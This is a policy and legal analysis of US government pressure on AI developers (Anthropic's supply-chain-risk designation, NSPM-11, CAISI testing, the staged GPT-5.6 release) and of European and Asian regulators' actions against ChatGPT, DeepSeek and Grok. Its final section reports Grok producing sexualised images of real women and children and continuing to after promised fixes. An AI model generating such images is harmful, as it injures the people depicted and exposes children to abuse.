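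Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped some government users from doing what they wanted. The incident in the California court record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

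Anthropic repeated that it could not access a model after delivery. Katsas answered that the military would need newer versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. This argument is stronger than the claim about a hidden off switch, but it could apply to any leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, a developer's legal position could depend mainly on whether the department dislikes its particular restrictions.

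The statute also required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could choose a clean break because checking every contractor's possible uses of Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain. It also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the court that it did not receive the formal section 4713 determination until 19 March. The company then sent its objections, which Hegseth rejected on 3 June. The majority held that any earlier error had therefore done no harm.

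Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

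The 2018 wording helps the majority, because Congress wrote "any person" where it had written "adversary" in 2010, and put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Henderson's reading fits better with the law's origin in the Kaspersky affair, when officials feared secret access by a foreign government. The different wording of the two statutes also explains how the two courts could reach opposite results. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

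The disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had signed a large contract with it and acted only after the company refused the new term. That timeline is good evidence that the refusal prompted the break, but it does not explain as well why Hegseth also tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that formed part of the California case.

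Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 4713 designation remains in force.

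The designation may affect more business than it legally covers. During the California case, government lawyers said that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. The law firm Wiley lists these statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The statements do not settle what the broader section 4713 designation prohibits. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may find stopping easier than keeping its military work separate.

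### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the President require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before other work. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to get ventilators and vaccine supplies.

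Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic on 24 February but designated the company a risk instead. In her ruling six months later, Lin wrote that Hegseth had "proposed" using the Act, and no order under it against Anthropic has become public. She also noted that the two threats contradicted each other. Using the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

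An order under the Defense Production Act might not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the customer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or orders something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms, and that a Claude model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could have replied that the Act also lets the President allocate services and facilities, which is a broader power than requiring a company to fill certain orders first. No court has decided whether either power can force a developer to change a model.

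The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. The Biden administration used this power in an executive order of October 2023, which required companies training the largest AI models to report their plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require these reports. Trump revoked the order a year later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that his administration thereby gave up a tool for finding the kinds of risk that alarmed it after Mythos. Officials might not have predicted every ability of the new model from the reports, but they could have demanded its test results without depending on Anthropic's cooperation.

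### NSPM-11 and developers' safety limits

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum to national security agencies meant to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models from foreign adversaries. It also tells agencies to use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that agency personnel depend on. The memorandum binds agencies, so a developer has to comply only if it accepts such a clause in a contract.

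The phrase "knowledge and approval" could apply to the whole list or only to modifications. On the first reading, an agency could approve a model that refuses certain tasks. On the second, a developer could not keep any means of preventing use, even one the agency had agreed to.

The effect on a developer's safety limits would depend on how the developer enforces them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can suspend a customer or withdraw the model, so an agency would probably want a copy on government systems. Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, already runs on such systems. Its monitoring software can record a risk score for each request but cannot block the request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two prohibitions on military use therefore existed only as contract terms, and Anthropic had no direct way to know whether the department was complying with them.

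Limits that come from training are harder to separate from the product. A model trained to refuse requests for help with biological weapons will also refuse them on a classified network. If an agency treats every unwanted refusal as a way to "prevent use", the developer may have to train a special version with fewer refusals and check that the changes have not made it less reliable. The approval requirement could also slow safety fixes, because a developer that discovered a serious jailbreak would need permission before changing the military's copy, although the military would have good reason to test the change first.

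Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Just Security that the memorandum contains "conflicting impulses", because the administration wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the choices that companies build into it. A week after Trump issued the memorandum, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to cut off allied governments' access to models that some of them were using to find security flaws.

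### Control over suppliers and punishment

The government has a reasonable case for wanting control. Commanders answer to elected leaders, who answer to voters and the courts, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. A military that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work. It can't easily negotiate with a supplier over each new use, and any hesitation could get people killed. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. That arrangement could fail in a war even if officials could always reach the company.

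However, most of this is a reason to buy from another supplier. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and federal contracts normally let the government end them at its convenience. Notice & Comment points out that the department chose a rarely used security statute over the ordinary ways of winding down a contract. If the department had only cancelled the contract, Anthropic would have lost one customer. With the designation, the department also told other customers that the company was a danger to national security. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business.

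The effect of the demand for "all lawful uses" also depends on how much the law prohibits. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It is an internal policy that the Defense Department can rewrite, and NSPM-11 directed the department to update it. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses therefore accepts limits that its customer can loosen.

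Punishing companies through purchasing decisions may also make the military's supply less secure. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Some companies might therefore avoid defence work, and those that remained might be slower to admit that a model is unreliable. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media. Such allegations could also make companies less likely to believe a real warning.

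Contract terms could be more useful than exclusion when a new AI capability surprises the government. The Defense Department could require its AI suppliers to disclose dangerous new abilities before release, or to let government experts test each model. Other customers would benefit from what the tests found, but only developers that wanted the department's business would have to agree. If a developer refused, the department could stop using its model, but that would not take the model off the market or make it safer for the public.

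## Voluntary model review and the pressure behind it

US government experts could test unreleased models well before the June executive order, without a purchasing contract. The order added a second, partly classified procedure, which is also voluntary for developers. Before that procedure was ready, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request, and critics began to ask how much choice developers had.

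### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements on 29 August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect new instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

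By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can measure a model's full abilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

CAISI cannot delay a release or make a developer fix a problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Cooperating with CAISI does not protect a developer from action by the rest of the government. Anthropic had an agreement, and the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the Commerce Department restricted the model three days after it came out.

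### The procedure in the order

Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May. He cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, and said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials had also spent weeks arguing over how restrictive the testing programme should be and how far to make it mandatory.

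The procedure in the final order starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to develop it and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST, which includes CAISI, though the order does not name CAISI. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI also works on biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

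A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials. Designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. If the developer chooses to continue, it gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and patch flaws in its own systems before criminals can use the same model to attack them.

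Under the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, and the text sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer that accepted both stages could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell its model to everyone. Fortune (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before "broader release", which could wrongly suggest that the public waits no more than a month.

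The order does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming. It gives them no power to delay the release, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

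The Congressional Research Service points out that the procedure could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about these models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The largest version, Sol, matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy.

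The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. Both are White House offices that coordinate policy across government and do not regulate companies. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Kevin Hassett claimed that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos until officials were ready, which would suggest an earlier case if true.

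On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

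Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview began on Friday with around 20 companies. OpenAI's public statement describes the government's role more mildly than Altman's memo does. It calls the customers trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. Approving each customer gives the government much more control than that. The memo is probably the better guide to what OpenAI expected, because Altman was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to carry it out, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants.

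OpenAI complied with the process but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer networks. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The order's procedure was not yet in place for GPT-5.6, because the benchmark and the voluntary framework were not due until August. The administration borrowed the idea of giving trusted partners early access but had announced no threshold for models to meet. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed.

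### The framework finished in August

An official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House kept the contents secret and would not say when companies would start using the framework, Constantin reports. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But the order does not require the framework to be classified, and publishing basic rules on deadlines, partners and appeals would not reveal the tests.

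The secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published, and that the government had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller one may not know whether they cover its model.

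The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages in September, but the government had blacked out almost everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages beyond evidence that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret regulation "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

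Several senators also wrote to the administration for information. In October, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked in Lawfare who had access to the framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute also needs developers' consent to test their models.

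On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk among those present. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the pact as a framework for self-regulation. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the officials who ask a developer to delay a model also supervise the experts who test it, developers may find it harder to trust the test results.

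Outsiders know little about how the government handled models released between September and December. They don't know which models the NSA has designated or when the framework took effect, so they cannot easily tell whether a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went through it or whether the government asked for changes. The pause in AI-powered cryptography research that the NSA requested is better documented. It shows that developers were still accepting government requests in the autumn, but it applied to their research, not to the release of a finished model.

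### Comparison with a licence

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary only in name. He says the export order, the GPT-5.6 preview and the unpublished framework together created a licensing system, though none of them did so alone. He accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that one President can decide which models reach the market, and who gets them first, without rules from Congress. He gives the example of an administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the order would not clearly prevent it.

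Drug approval is a useful comparison with voluntary model review because a US drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug.

| | New drug | Procedure in the June order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is release without permission illegal? | Yes | No | No, although Commerce might have imposed an export licence requirement |
| What standard applies? | Safety and effectiveness, under a statute and published rules | A classified threshold for designation; no standard for release | None published |
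| Who gets early access? | Mainly patients in trials that the FDA allows | Partners chosen by the developer and the government | Customers approved one by one, according to Altman |
| How long is the review? | The law sets a deadline, though the FDA often takes longer | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Twelve days from preview to reported clearance |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, to a federal court | The order creates no right to sue | There was no formal decision to appeal against |

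GPT-5.6 resembled a licensed product because the government approved its customers and then its general release. The main difference is that OpenAI could have ignored the government's request without breaking any known law. Whether the approval was still a licence in practice depends on what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused.

The timing supports Conner. OpenAI agreed to the request less than two weeks after a Commerce Department order had made Anthropic's newest models unavailable, and Altman had just spoken to Lutnick, who signed the order. Altman wrote publicly that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", so the request clearly changed the release. In July the head of BIS told Congress that companies now knew about his agency's tools for limiting the spread of models. That seems like a reason for the next company to cooperate, but he said it after OpenAI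 had already done so.

There are other explanations for OpenAI's decision. A source told Axios that OpenAI was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, when no order required it, so a staged release was already a normal precaution for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI also said it favoured a phased release because its tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. Fortune notes that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI may have complied partly from fear and partly because it thought the request was reasonable, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

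Conner's description fits Anthropic better, because the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the company and could bring it back. OpenAI's case shows that other developers will accept similar restrictions without an order, at least for a couple of weeks. But Washington has this influence only over companies that want or need good relations with it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, and CAISI assessed the model only after anyone could download it. An ordinary licensing law could not easily have stopped Z.ai either.

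Informal approval can in some ways be worse for an American developer than a licence. A licensing agency usually has to publish its criteria and explain a refusal, while a developer that receives an informal request may have to guess what officials want. But informal approval can be faster and easier to change, which is useful when officials don't yet know what to test for.

### When a request becomes coercion

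American officials may ask companies to do things and criticise those that refuse, but the First Amendment stops them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not prosecute anyone or ban a book, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Court treated the notices as censorship because a reasonable distributor would not have felt free to ignore them.

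*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. In 2017 her department began investigating insurance policies sold through the NRA, a gun-rights group, some of which broke state law. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo then told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of such business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action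 meant to punish or suppress speech.

Lower courts usually consider the official's tone, their power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is mixed. The two White House offices that made the request had no regulatory power over OpenAI, but Lutnick did, and he had used his regulatory power against a direct competitor that month. No public account describes an explicit threat, and OpenAI's own description of the arrangement as voluntary would weaken a claim of coercion. A court would want to know what Lutnick said to Altman on 24 June.

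A challenger would also have to show that releasing a model is speech, because the rule in *Bantam Books* would not apply otherwise. Rhode Island wanted to keep books from readers, and the NRA accused Vullo of trying to weaken a political organisation because of its views. The government's stated concern about GPT-5.6, by contrast, was what people could do with it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal paper on restricting dangerous AI, argues that the government should address questions about machine speech and expressive software before it acts.

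### Getting an accepted request into court

Without a free-speech claim, a company could argue that officials had exceeded their statutory powers. But courts generally review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is final and has legal consequences. A request formally has no legal consequences, and the President's own decisions are not subject to the Act. A company that agrees to a request by telephone may also have no document to challenge, unlike one that receives an export order by letter.

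The company may not want to sue anyway. It will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, and a two-week delay would probably hurt it less than a long public dispute. By the time a judge could hold a hearing, the company may have released the model, which would normally end the case. Courts make an exception for short disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties. OpenAI could have tried to use that exception if the government had asked for a similar delay to its next model.

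In both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, someone other than the company under pressure brought the case. The publishers sued when a distributor stopped selling their books, and the NRA sued over threats to its insurers. A software company without early access to GPT-5.6 could try a similar suit, but to have standing, it would have to show a real injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the platforms had also removed such posts for their own reasons, and the users could not show that government pressure was likely to harm them again.

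Altman said publicly that the government caused the delay, which would make that easier for OpenAI's customers to prove. They would have more trouble showing that they had a right to the model, or that a court order could still help them after July. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asked in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring such cases. He expected the courts to settle the June disputes eventually.

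The NSA's requests about cryptography might make a better test case, because publishing a mathematical proof is much closer to ordinary speech than selling access to a model. A researcher whose employer withheld a finished paper at the NSA's request could point to a specific thing the government had kept them from saying. But the researcher would still have to show that the employer would have published the paper without the request, and an AI company can keep its employees' work secret for its own commercial reasons.

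## Privacy, consumer-protection and online-safety regulators

A privacy regulator can investigate a chatbot without its developer's consent. Once a chatbot is open to the public, its developer is handling personal data and making promises to consumers, and some users may be creating illegal images with it. Laws written for websites, shops and social networks already cover these activities, and some let a regulator act within days. An order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, more than three years before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

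### Powers over products in public use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU and process their personal data, for example by collecting, storing or using it. Under Article 58, a national authority can demand information, order a company to change its practices, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a ban usually means the company has to close the service in that country.

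The authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads any case that affects several countries. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. In an emergency, Article 66 of the GDPR lets another country's authority impose its own order immediately, but the order applies only in that country and lasts at most three months. The authority can then ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for an urgent binding decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this procedure in July 2023 to stop Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their online behaviour. That autumn the Board extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area.

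Online-safety laws deal with content. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission supervises those platforms directly.

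In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation. In July 2023 it demanded them from OpenAI and asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. It can also order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

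| Law | Whom it reaches | Fastest formal measure | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies that process the personal data of people in the EU | An immediate ban on processing | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | A court order that blocks the service or cuts off its payments | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
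| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, above all the largest | Temporary measures, if there is early evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses that deal with consumers | A court injunction | Usually none for a first violation; fines for breaking an earlier order |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

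On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach that involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

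The breach prompted the order, but the Garante had other complaints. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its later decision fining OpenAI, mentions inaccurate information about people and the lack of an age check, although OpenAI said the service was for users over 13. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for training its models on it.

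ChatGPT had been available for four months, so the emergency was not obvious. Carlo Blengino, a lawyer whom Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, objected that the president had claimed the matter was too urgent to convene the full authority and had signed the order alone, without explaining why it was urgent. The other members ratified the order on 8 April.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the conditions for ChatGPT's return. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and give them a way to correct false statements about themselves. If correction was technically impossible, it could delete the data instead. It also had to ask Italian users their age and stop relying on its contract with them as the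 legal basis for training on their data. It had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

Public worry about AI that spring went well beyond privacy. The week before the order, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories feared propaganda, lost jobs and uncontrollable systems. The Garante had no power over these, and its conditions did not make ChatGPT less capable. The demand for corrections came closest to addressing these fears, because chatbots do invent facts, but it covered only facts about identifiable people. Even the age check was weak, since a child could enter a false age.

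In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports that the court annulled the fine on procedural grounds, without finding that OpenAI had obeyed the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision, so the case belonged to the Irish authority.

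After this ruling, the emergency power is stronger than the power to punish. OpenAI had made the changes Italy wanted almost three years before the court ruled. In March 2023, any national authority could act against OpenAI because it had no EU office. Today the Garante would normally have to use Article 66, with its three-month limit, or persuade Ireland to act.

### The orders against DeepSeek

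On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best American models and reportedly cost much less to train. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors doubted that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed, and American officials asked whether their export controls had failed.

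On 28 January, the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and how it trained its models, and gave it 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy, 2025). The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2025).

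This order was stricter than the one against OpenAI. Adriano D'Ottavio, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, describes it in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* as immediate and definitive, meaning that it needed no later decision to become permanent. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, traces it to the same provision of Article 58 and to the authority's concern that DeepSeek's handling of data was opaque. The companies' reply probably hurt them, since the Garante had eased its order against OpenAI once that company offered to cooperate.

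South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got a similar result by negotiating. DeepSeek admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and on 15 February it stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea on the Commission's recommendation, though existing users could keep using it. In April the Commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, including sending what users had typed to one Chinese company. DeepSeek agreed to make changes, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

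Other governments used different powers. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, which they could do because they owned them. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, using the procedure for reporting illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. That month Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case over whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

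None of these measures dealt with R1's abilities, which had alarmed investors and American officials. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so a programmer in Milan could still download it and run it on her own computer. That would solve the privacy problem, because her data would never reach China, but she would still have the model's full abilities.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photograph and ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the person in it. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). At least 23,000 of them showed child sexual abuse, according to the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle in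 *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Governments in Asia acted fastest. On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within a week. Officials in these countries could block access without first proving a case in court. All three restored access by early February after promises of better safeguards.

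Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January, demanded an explanation by Friday and opened a formal investigation the following Monday (Ofcom, 2026). To block Grok, Ofcom would have to ask a court, which under the Online Safety Act may order blocking only if it is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm. Ofcom reserves this step for the most serious continuing violations, partly because blocking a large social network would also restrict much lawful speech.

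X changed Grok before any regulator had finished investigating. It first limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, and by 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. So many governments were complaining at once that nobody can say which of them persuaded the company. The changes were incomplete. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cited a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

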